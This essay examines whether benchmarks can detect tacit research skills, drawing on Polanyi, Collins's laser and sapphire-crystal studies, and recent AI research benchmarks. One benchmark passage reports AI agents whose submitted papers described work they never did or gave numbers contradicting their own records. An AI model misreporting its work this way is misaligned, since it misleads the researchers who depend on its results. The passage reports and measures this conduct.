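# Can benchmarks detect the tacit skills a year-long research collaborator needs?

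## Tacit skill, benchmarks and what it would mean to detect one with the other

Tacit knowledge is ability that people pick up through contact with others and that nobody has put, or can put, into words, diagrams or instructions. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The idea comes from philosophy and the sociology of science, where observers watched scientists try to copy each other's experiments from published accounts and often fail until they had spent time with someone who could already do the work. In computer science, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with each other or with people. People now judge whether an AI system is fit for research largely by its benchmark scores. If a year of research with colleagues depends on abilities that nobody has written down, a written test with fixed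 scoring might miss them, or it might detect them indirectly because a system without them would fail.

### Polanyi's idea

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi thought the same was true of much that universities teach in laboratories and hospitals. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside.

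An obvious reply is that people teach such skills all the time, so somebody must be able to tell them. Polanyi answered that the teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not say. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, used a formula to show how little telling can help. A cyclist who is tipping over at an angle α stays up by steering into the fall along a curve of radius r, where

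r ∝ v²/α

and v is the speed. The physics behind it is short. Turning requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and this has to match the effect of gravity on the leaning rider, which for small angles is about gα. A faster rider therefore needs a wider curve, and a rider who is tipping further needs a tighter one. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this.

The sociologist Harry Collins, however, suggested that a robot with much faster reactions could use the formula, so that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all" (quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). The essay, a critique of Collins, makes the fair objection that what a robot can do with a formula changes nothing about what the human cyclist knows. Collins's remark is more useful for testing machines, though. Even if people can learn a skill only by practice, a machine may acquire it another way.

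Polanyi drew a much stronger conclusion, that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because even a written rule needs someone who understands how to apply it. On that view, every passed test would show some tacit knowledge, if only of how to read the instructions, so the question of whether benchmarks can detect tacit skill becomes too easy. The more useful question is which tacit skills a test can show, and answering it requires a finer classification.

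### Collins's five kinds and three kinds

Collins has studied physicists at work since the early 1970s, beginning with a new type of laser that nobody could build from journal articles alone. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. This definition is broad because it includes much that scientists could write down but have not. Collins divided tacit knowledge into five kinds. His examples come mostly from the laboratory, but cooking can illustrate the first four.

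- Concealed knowledge: the expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it. A chef publishes a recipe and leaves out the anchovy.
- Mismatched salience: the two parties attend to different things, so the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. A cook with a gas hob never mentions that the pan must cool quickly, and a reader with a slow electric plate never thinks to enquire.
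- Ostensive knowledge: pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys what words and pictures cannot, such as how sticky a bread dough should be.
- Unrecognized knowledge: the expert does something important without realising that it matters, and the learner copies it unawares. A baker always leaves the dough on the shelf above the boiler, the apprentice does likewise, and neither has noticed that the warmth makes the loaf rise.
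- Uncognized knowledge: people do a thing without knowing how they do it, as when they form acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins adds "uncognizable", because some philosophers think nobody will ever be able to explain such abilities.

Collins says tacit knowledge can become explicit when people talk and watch each other, or when the science advances and somebody works out what an unnoticed habit was doing. A habit may also spread by contact until the whole field has it, still unspoken, or an engineer may build the procedure into a machine that needs no special skill. Someone writing a test of a technique in its tenth year can therefore include things that nobody could have written down in its first. Tacit skill is hardest to test at the frontier, which is also where people most want research help.

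In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) later regrouped tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it stays unwritten. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, and it includes concealed knowledge and mismatched salience. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language or the understanding a cyclist needs to ride in traffic.

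In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He means that no series of small steps leads from what anyone knows now to making collective knowledge explicit, though he allows that some genius may manage it. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on collective standards. The three kinds of knowledge usually occur together, and Collins says they feel alike to the person who lacks them.

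Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that relational knowledge is not tacit, because one person knows it explicitly and the other is ignorant of it. This seems right as a point about terminology, but it makes little difference to testing, since the ignorant person still needs contact with the one who knows. Taber's more serious objection is that if people can detect the social cues that guide their behavior, somebody could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins denies this, and much of the disagreement about AI collaborators depends on which of them is right.

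### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark pairs a task with a metric, and together they stand for the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

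Tests of AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, have more parts. Each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench has a written instruction, a sealed software environment, a suite of automatic checks and a reference solution that demonstrates a valid approach, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Some benchmarks add a human baseline. To get one, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses these times to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the agent is predicted to finish at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

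Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues divide it into parts, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability (content validity), whether they resemble real settings (ecological validity) and whether the score predicts later performance (predictive validity). Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline. Only about half offered any evidence of construct validity. The sample ends in 2024, so it leaves out the long research tasks that followed, and the figures are best read as a description of the practices those newer tests departed from.

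*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tests, in which AI agents write a follow-up to a scientific paper. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 problems. Each scientist proposed an unpublished direction and had to "verbalize the criteria" for success. An AI agent turned the answers into a task description and two rubrics, which are lists of separately scored requirements, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agent under test received the original paper, its code and data, the direction, the knowledge needed to pursue it and the conditions for success. A submission was valid only if it met every requirement for integrity (no invented or unverifiable claims), for completeness and for reaching the scientist's standard.

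None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met every requirement. The integrity check alone was enough to fail 114 of them, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Zero is a harsh summary, since missing a single requirement fails a submission. The judge was also an AI model, GPT-6-Astra, which competed too and passed the integrity check more often than any other agent, on 11 of its 15 submissions. But the integrity failures are hard to dismiss, and they concern requirements that the scientists had managed to put into words. The scoring left out whatever the scientists could not put into words, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do on that.

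### Where the skill can drop out

A task writer can remove the need for tacit skill from a benchmark by supplying the context. Lee and colleagues did this deliberately, because they wanted the difficulty to lie in carrying out the research, with no information hidden from the agent. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), each task also comes with the information that a scientist would normally use, although the agent must find its own path through the analysis. To write such a task, someone has to work out what a stranger would need to know. In a case of mismatched salience, the expert fails to do this, so a well-written task already includes the information that a collaborator would have had to notice was missing.

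METR makes its tasks self-contained so that neither AI agents nor human professionals are at a disadvantage, though it points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code. It compares its human participants to new hires or freelance contractors. These low-context workers are capable but new to a project, whereas high-context workers already know its history, people and materials. Because the human participants also lack this context, comparing agents with them cannot show what the tasks leave out.

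Requiring a checkable answer removes more of the tacit skill from a benchmark. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) excluded tasks with purely subjective outputs, and tasks without the materials for reproducible scoring, when selecting its 300 scientific workflows. The choice is understandable, since a score that nobody can reproduce is of little use, but it also excludes tacit judgments like the master baker's sense of what will pass as a good loaf. Some benchmarks partly get around this. About half the directions in *Into the Unknown* are exploratory, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question, though a scientist has still written out in advance what would count as success.

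Benchmark tasks usually end within hours. METR (2026), a note by a main author on the organisation's time-horizon work, acknowledges that METR has no tasks with repeated exchanges between an agent and a person, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. An agent that cuts a corner in such a test never has to deal with a colleague who later relied on the result.

### Register, diagnose, predict

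"Detect" can mean three things here. A test registers a skill if the score changes when the skill is missing. It diagnoses the skill if the score shows which skill is missing. It is predictive if the score forecasts performance over a year of joint work.

In an astronomy example from *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to reproduce a published estimate of how widely a population of old stars spreads around the centre of the Milky Way. They recovered the general pattern but not the published figure of about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 8,800 light years. The original astronomy paper left three choices open: which stars to include (three options), whether to mask part of the sky (two) and whether to correct a small known bias in the distance measurements (two). Wang and colleagues ran all 12 combinations and got answers from 2.16 to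 3.53 kiloparsecs. One combination, which included the correction, gave about 2.70.

The paper gave the size of the correction, and the agents had read it, but they did not see that it bore on the later calculation. Wang and colleagues suppose that an experienced astronomer would make this connection by intuition. Missing it changed the answer, so the test could detect the failure, but the wrong number alone could not identify the cause. It could also have come from the choice of stars, a software fault or a gap in the paper. When the team audited 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, 11 left at least one necessary choice unstated. Only the twelve-way comparison revealed the cause. A right number would not have shown that an agent had made the connection, since an agent could also reach 2.70 by a lucky combination. Reproducing one figure also gives no evidence about how the agents would do after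 months in an astronomy group. Wang and colleagues do not name the models, so their result cannot be tied to any particular level of AI.

A score might also predict a good year without registering any tacit skill, because quick learners do well on both the test and the year's research. To show that a test registers a skill, somebody has to compare performances with and without it, for instance by testing the same person before and after a visit to an expert.

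### What a collaborator does over a year

A collaborator has to help find the problem, whereas a contractor is given one, solves it and leaves. Polanyi held that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that scientists are guided by the first hints of a discovery, which they cannot put into words. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientists had done the problem-finding before the agents began.

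A collaborator also has to know when to distrust a result. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The paper's author was a physics professor, and one reader granted that the work was "professionally done", but the group still recognised it as fringe science and declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people kept citing one another, and the paper belonged to a tired genre of attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne concede that somebody could build an index of self-citation, but it is hard to know where to set the threshold.

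The survey shows how these physicists decide, but not whether they decide well. Taber describes one case where such judgement worked and another where it failed. Robert Millikan threw out many runs when he measured the charge of the electron, without giving substantive reasons, and came closer to the modern value than he would have with the full data. When two chemists announced cold fusion, many laboratories reported replicating it, and most later withdrew the claim. A test of this skill would need cases where later work has settled who was right.

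The habits of the group are also tacit. Some are of the unrecognized kind, which Collins says a visitor can pick up without either party realising that anything important has passed between them. Others concern the wider field. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on AI in social science, lists field politics, networks of trust, editorial culture, timing and a sense of which questions are live and which are settled. No one writes these down for newcomers, and a task of a few hours gives little chance to absorb them.

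Asking the right person the right question is a skill. Because of mismatched salience, the learner often cannot frame the question, and Collins found that the two parties solved this problem by watching each other work. Choosing whom to ask also takes judgement. Collins and Evans's *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* argues that scientists need collective tacit knowledge to judge each other's competence and trustworthiness, especially in new research, where experiments conflict and nobody yet knows which to believe.

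Finally, a collaborator has to earn trust, which affects the research itself. Tacit skill makes it hard to know how long replicating an experiment should take, so a scientist who keeps failing must decide whether to continue. One physicist told Collins that anyone who did not already know that a helium–neon laser could work would never believe it, because lining one up takes so much patience. Trust in the person who reported a result can persuade a colleague to keep trying for another month. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins said that such trust grows in small groups that meet face to face. His surveys of scientists who had moved their meetings online suggested the same, though he admitted that the numbers were small.

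### Two opposing answers

One answer is that a benchmark can detect a tacit skill by setting a task hard enough that nobody can finish it without that skill. On this view, whoever finishes the task has the skill, however they acquired it. Budding (2025) gives this view some support in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it.

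The other answer is that the skill exists in relations between people, which a fixed task excludes. Collins and Thorne argue that science at its frontier depends on spoken exchange within closed groups of experts, which language models cannot join, or at least do not now join. On this view, a harder fixed task would still not test the skill.

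## Building a laser from published instructions

In the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. Harry Collins, then a master's student in sociology, visited them to find out how they were learning to build it. In *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he reported that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone. In an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he recalls that he had been thinking of the builders as people learning a language, and that a referee suggested the term "tacit knowledge" long after he had written the paper.

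### Why the laser was hard to build

A gas laser feeds energy into a gas, usually with an electric current, and the molecules release it as a beam of light between two mirrors. Denser gas has more molecules to do this, so many laboratories in the late 1960s were raising the pressure to get more power. But current does not spread evenly through dense gas. Wherever it flows a little more easily, it heats the gas, and the hot gas conducts better and draws more current, until nearly all of the current runs through one bright thread. This thread, called an arc, leaves most of the gas without the energy it needs. Arcs usually form above a few torr, and normal air pressure is 760 torr.

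TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". The designers sent the current across a tube of carbon dioxide instead of along it, so that a manageable voltage could bridge the gap. They used pulses too short for an arc to build up. In the first version, the "pin-bar" laser, the current jumped from a row of pins to a bar. In the later "double discharge" lasers, a preliminary discharge prepared the gas and triggered the main pulse.

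This was small-scale science. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built a pin-bar laser could build another in a few days. A double discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining.

The Canadian laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had a laser running early in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. A referee then rejected its first paper as not particularly interesting. Most British scientists heard the news from a short note in *New Scientist* about a "plywood laser", and the first journal article followed six months later.

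### Finding the builders

Collins found the British laboratories by snowball sampling, asking at each one for the names of others. This method could easily miss a group that had built the laser from the papers without talking to anyone, and such a group would have refuted his main finding. He therefore sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the national research council and searched for papers that cited the original articles. The checks turned up three, four and one laboratory respectively, all of which he already knew about.

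That is reassuring, although the checks were loose nets. Suppose that each was as likely to catch an isolated laboratory as it was to catch one of the seven, and that they worked independently. The chance that such a laboratory escaped all three is then

4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. A hidden success was unlikely, but the search could not rule it out.

Collins interviewed the scientists in depth at each laboratory and looked over the apparatus. He later conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He also had an unusually clear test of success, because a working laser's beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, as he told Physics Today. He had no such test when he turned to gravitational-wave detectors, because physicists were still arguing about what a working detector should detect.

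### How the skill travelled

Several laboratories tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, and all failed. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins counted twelve links through which the skill spread, four of which involved someone moving for a long period as a visiting fellow, student or temporary worker.

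Most of the links came from existing relationships. Six followed earlier exchanges of information, and five more came through personal contacts; one arose because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of a man from another department of the source laboratory. Only one link began with a letter to strangers, and it seemed fragile until students went to work at the strangers' laboratory.

To learn to build a laser, people needed contact with someone who had already built one. Two of Collins's respondents tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

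Contact with a successful builder did not guarantee a working laser either. Laboratories often visited one, went home, failed, and had to telephone or go back. According to Collins this was inevitable, because the successful builders did not know what made the laser work. One of them had four theories about it that contradicted each other. A British group that entered the field too late to be in Collins's sample built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it work or explain why, and gave up. In his 2018 interview with Fetz, Collins calls the result "very clean", with working lasers only where people had spent time with successful builders. The result in the original paper is messier, since visits helped but did not always lead to a working laser.

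### The lead and the banister rail

The laser fires when a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, discharges through the gas. A circuit diagram shows the capacitor's connection as a line, but not how long the lead should be. Somebody working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. Collins told Physics Today that this version did not work because the long lead had too much inductance. A builder who had seen a working laser made a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

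Inductance is the tendency of a circuit to oppose a change in current, and a longer wire has more of it. When a capacitor C discharges through an inductance L, and the resistance is small, the current reaches its peak after a time

t = (π/2)√(LC)

These round figures are illustrative and do not come from Collins. A wire adds roughly one microhenry of inductance per metre. With a 20-nanofarad capacitor, the current peaks after about 70 billionths of a second if the lead is 10 centimetres long, and after about 220 billionths if it is one metre long. The pulse must finish before an arc can form, so a longer lead can make the design fail even though the circuit diagram is the same.

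The builders who copied the frame did not know any of this. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that in that case nobody had *knowledge* of the lead, tacit or otherwise, because the short leads came from copying and not from any sensitivity to their length. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "knowledge", and it also affects what a test can show, because a working laser is primarily evidence about the apparatus and only secondarily about its builder.

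One model of double discharge laser needed electrodes with a particular curved shape, the Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and wrongly gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another made templates and filed the metal roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these methods were completely successful. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

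The equations described the shape but not how far a builder could depart from it. The master baker's tolerance for an odd loaf depends on collective standards, but this limit depends on physics, so somebody could find it by experiment and write it down. "Keep the lead short" and "banister rail will do" are easy to say once somebody knows them. The laser study is therefore good evidence about skill that nobody had yet put into words, which Collins would later call unrecognized knowledge, but much weaker evidence about skill that nobody could ever put into words.

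### Secrets and things nobody knew

Other people were withholding some of the knowledge the learners lacked. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and the smaller ones feared that a larger laboratory would take their ideas and get ahead. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, but a host might show only part of the equipment, or answer every question and volunteer nothing. One scientist told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." The tactic works when visitors do not know which details are important enough to ask about.

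Competition also kept the learners apart. Apart from the defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon, there were six British laboratories, and in eight of the 15 possible pairs, neither laboratory knew of the other's work on the laser. When the interviews revealed the names, nobody got in touch. British laboratories usually got help from Grimbledon, which was so far ahead that it had little to fear from helping. The one Scottish laboratory relied on American scientists instead, and some latecomers that approached less advanced British laboratories got a guarded response.

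The papers also left out details. A member of Origin said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it." These omissions may explain much of the failure to build the laser from written sources, and a more generous author could have supplied the missing details.

However, secrecy does not explain the failures that followed open visits, because the hosts themselves had missed the important details. A better example comes from Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, in which he returned to the laser. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a scientist who had already built one working laser found it surprisingly difficult to build a second, although explicit instructions were available. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation for his difficulty, since he had built the first laser himself.

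### How far the result holds

In *Changing Order*, Collins went further than the original paper, arguing that everyone who copied the laser must have got a crucial part of the knowledge from personal contact and discussion, since nobody had succeeded from written sources alone. This doesn't quite follow, because the successful builders had also spent a long time on trial and error. Either the contact or the trial and error could have supplied what was missing, and a keen laboratory probably did more of both.

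Trial and error can be enough, because Origin had nobody to learn from. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were also no more than six months behind Origin with the double discharge laser. Collins therefore allows that somebody might reinvent the device without reading about it. Contact seems to have saved most laboratories a great deal of time without being strictly necessary.

Someone must have put into words whatever the builders learned by telephone, because a caller cannot watch or feel anything. But a call, unlike a paper, let them ask questions and get answers. Some of the advantage of personal contact in this study probably came from that, so the contrast between written and personal transfer is an imperfect guide to the contrast between explicit and tacit knowledge.

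Collins acknowledges that he picked one small set of scientists to illustrate an argument, from a field he thought unusually suitable for it. The work was new, so the scientists had not absorbed the necessary skills during their training, and it was experimental, so the skill was visible in objects on a bench. We cannot infer from twelve links in such a field how often written instructions fail in science generally.

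In 1974 Collins wrote that the publications seemed to have contained no significant information, and that the early ones did little more than claim priority. But in 2021 he told Physics Today that the journals had contained "very good information". He may have had different articles in mind, because a much fuller one had appeared in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* shortly before his 1974 paper. It gave scale drawings, electrical and mechanical layouts, photographs, instructions for making a tool to machine the electrodes, and manufacturers' part numbers.

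An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from this article, but the scientists first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to contract out the machining. Collins was still waiting for the outcome when he published, and remarked that it should be interesting. However, because the builders had already spoken to the authors, the outcome could no longer show whether the article alone was enough to build a working laser.

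Collins gave a more general answer in a 2010 passage from *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, which appears in *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a post on the business blog Commoncog. He wrote that scientists who used only published papers failed, even though some of the papers included machining instructions and part numbers. Only those who had spent time with successful builders could succeed. He does not mention the American laboratory there, or say how many groups tried the fullest instructions without speaking to anyone. So there is good evidence that sparse instructions fail, but rather little that very full ones do. This gap matters for benchmarks because benchmark writers try hard to make their instructions full.

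### The laser as a test

Switching on the laser is useful as a test because it reveals missing skills even when the examiner has never heard of them. In 1971 nobody could have written a rubric that included the length of the lead, but a laser with too long a lead still failed. This supports the view that a hard enough task will detect tacit skill, provided that the task is the real one and that whoever sets it has not already done the work that requires the skill, such as mounting the capacitor in its frame.

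Even so, a single trial could mislead. One of Collins's respondents said that laboratories did not normally demonstrate their big lasers because they worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. Taken literally, a visitor who tested a good laser on a single day would wrongly fail it four times out of five. If the days were independent, the chance of such a mistake would fall below 5% only after 14 failures in a row (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). A pass can also mislead, because someone who happened to put the capacitor in the right place would pass without having learned anything. The scientist who had trouble with his second laser had already passed once. One success is therefore a poor guide to the next attempt at the same job, and it is unlikely to predict much about a year of different jobs.

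Above all, it is hard to tell what is wrong with a laser just from the fact that it does not work. The British group with the exact copy could clearly see that it had failed, but could not use that to find the fault. Someone had to look at the apparatus and know what to look for. A scientist at Origin once did this with another laboratory's laser, and saw that it worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that everyone then thought insignificant. He told Collins that he could see this only because of his previous experience.

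## Measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings

Smoke from the wall shows that a TEA laser is working, but a faulty laser gives its builder very little information. Collins later studied a measurement in which every attempt produced a number, so scientists who failed could see how far off they were. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported that it could make a sapphire crystal keep vibrating, or ring, for far longer than physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could. A Glasgow group measured ringing times in the same range in June 1999, after its members had worked beside Russian colleagues for a total of three weeks. Collins interviewed them and watched them work that summer.

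The physicists wanted the measurement for gravitational-wave detectors, which bounce laser light off heavy mirrors to measure tiny changes in the distance between them. Heat makes the mirrors vibrate. If the mirror material has very little internal friction, most of this vibration stays close to the mirror's natural frequencies, where it is less likely to mask a signal. Sapphire seemed to have less friction than any other candidate.

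### What the number means

Physicists describe how well an object rings by its quality factor, Q:

Q = πfτ

Here f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time its amplitude takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. The Moscow State group claimed a Q of 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. At 40 kilohertz, a typical frequency for these small crystals, that makes τ about 53 minutes. Nobody outside Moscow State had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which at the same frequency makes τ less than seven minutes. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) gives the room-temperature record as 3 × 10⁸, lower than Collins's figure but still six times the best Western value of the time.

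An experimenter can calculate the decay rate from the early part of the decay, without waiting the full 53 minutes. Murray (2008), in *Measurement of the Mechanical Loss of Test Mass Materials*, a Glasgow doctoral thesis, plots the logarithm of the amplitude against time and calculates the loss from the slope. According to Collins, measuring a good crystal took about 20 minutes. In that time the amplitude falls by 31% if Q is 4 × 10⁸. If Q is 2 × 10⁷, τ is about 160 seconds, and the amplitude also falls by 31%, but in one minute.

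To make a measurement, the experimenters hung a sapphire cylinder, 5 to 10 centimetres long, in a single loop of thread or wire. They clamped the ends of the loop above the crystal and pumped the air out of the chamber. They set the crystal vibrating with an oscillating electric field, then switched off the field and tracked how the vibration died away by reflecting a laser from a dot of aluminium on one end of the crystal.

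The crystal's own friction is only one of the ways it can lose energy. Some goes into the thread and the clamp, some into rubbing where the thread touches the crystal, and some into the remaining air. These losses add up:

1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (thread and clamp) + 1/Q (air) + …

If Moscow was right and a Western laboratory measured 5 × 10⁷ on an equally good crystal, only an eighth of the lost energy was going into the crystal's own friction. The experimenters could not tell from the number where the other seven-eighths went.

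### Two visits and the wrong crystal

Western physicists had several reasons to wonder about the Russian figure. One scientist told Collins that the experiments involved a lot of "black magic". The crystals might have been special, since the early Russian work had been for cruise-missile gyroscopes, and the Russians did nothing to discourage the idea. After the Cold War, few people in the West knew how to rank Russian research groups. Braginsky was well known, and the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had in effect sponsored him in the West for two decades. But an earlier experiment by the Moscow group had led to a public dispute with the American physicist Robert Dicke, which the American community never considered fully resolved.

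In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group did not achieve a high Q on either visit or see the Russians achieve one.

Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to be capable of a quality factor of 10⁸. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions, with several ringdowns each, and never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. The group had in effect been taking a test with a mistake in the answer key, and some of their disappointing readings may have been nearly right.

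Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. He and the Glasgow group worked for 90 hours from one Sunday to the next, and in mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the high Q did not depend on Russian crystals. A member of the group who had been present for Checkhov's visits then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian there. Collins reports this as news just received in his working paper of September 1999. *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials* (Sneddon, 2001), another Glasgow thesis, reports a Q of 2.59 × 10⁸, then the highest measured outside Russia.

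The Stanford measurement is the best evidence that the Glasgow physicists had acquired the skill, because Checkhov was not there to help. It is harder to establish what his visits contributed, because by June 1999 the group also had a better crystal and several more months of practice, and nobody had tried that crystal without him before they tried it with him. An Australian group reported an independent replication the following month, using tungsten wire. Contact therefore probably sped up learning but wasn't necessary, as with the laser.

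Sapphire did not become the standard mirror material. When it warms, it expands much more than fused silica, a very pure glass, and this creates another source of noise. Braginsky's own group discovered the problem, and other physicists called the news "the Braginsky bombshell". Room-temperature detectors kept using fused silica, while KAGRA in Japan uses sapphire mirrors and keeps them very cold.

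### What Checkhov did differently

The laser study left it unclear whether fuller instructions would have been enough. The sapphire physicists had more to read, because an English edition of the Moscow group's book had been available since 1985. It included a drawing of a crystal hanging from a very short loop, and recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal. Western laboratories still got low results. This shows how a reader can miss the importance of something already in print, but it doesn't settle whether full instructions would be enough, because Collins does not say how closely each laboratory followed the book.

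The Glasgow group had been using suspensions about as long as those planned for full-size detectors, while Checkhov made his as short as he could. A stretched thread has its own natural frequencies, and if one of them is close to the crystal's, energy drains from the crystal into the thread. These frequencies are v/2l apart, where v is the speed of waves along the thread and l is its length. If v were 200 metres a second, for example, a 40-centimetre thread would have a natural frequency every 250 hertz and a 4-centimetre thread would have one every 2,500 hertz, so an accidental match is much less likely with the short thread.

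The drawing in the book did not convey this, because a reader could easily take it for a schematic, as the laser builders did with the line in their circuit diagram. Collins classes the short suspension as either concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, because its length looks like a choice made for other reasons.

In *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, Locke, Tobar and Ivanov of the University of Western Australia measured how much the length of clean wire could matter. They got a Q of 1.0 × 10⁷ with 35.5 millimetres, 1.0 × 10⁸ with 37.5 millimetres and 2.9 × 10⁷ with 38 millimetres. This pattern agreed with a formula for which they cite Braginsky, so people could now calculate at least part of what had been craft.

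Checkhov also halved the Glasgow group's pumping time before each measurement, which had been about two and a half hours. He accepted 10 or even 100 times as much remaining air in trial runs and kept the best vacuum for the final run. This makes sense because the losses add together, so removing the last of the air hardly changes the reading while the thread and clamp are wasting most of the energy. Collins puts this in the same categories as the length of the thread, because a published report would probably not mention the pressure in trial runs.

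The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire for the loop. Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk, which the Russians had found better than other silks. Tungsten wire could double the Q, but only after careful polishing, and it was harder to clamp, so he used silk for most of the work and saved tungsten for the end. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply at the point where it entered, without cutting it. People could read that clamping was important, but the Glasgow group learned how many minute adjustments might be worth making by watching Checkhov. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, because we have no exact language for how much care to take.

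The grease is the best example of how little a correct instruction can convey. The Glasgow physicists had been using a laboratory grease, but switched to lard after watching Checkhov. One method was to grease a thick thread, wipe it, hang the crystal in it, and then swap it for a fine thread that sat in the faint track of lard the first had left. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. After one slightly disappointing run, an experimenter told Collins that they had probably not used quite enough grease, and that "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much".

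The other method was to draw the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. This worked well for some members of the group, but others had skin that was too dry, so the group began to record in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread. Collins thinks that knowing how to grease the thread combined mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. An outsider can still measure some of the effect of greasing. In the Australian experiments, a thin layer of grease raised Q by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5, depending on the length of the wire.

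The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, said that they mostly learned patience. Previously, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they would have been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would carry on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed the figure. He was right to be suspicious, because a poor clamp can produce the same wrong Q every time.

### Trust before the result

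The Glasgow group became convinced that the Russian results were genuine after only a few days in Moscow in 1998, almost a year before they measured a high Q themselves. The Russians worked with a care and integrity that impressed them. "Occasionally you meet somebody and you just know," Donald told Collins.

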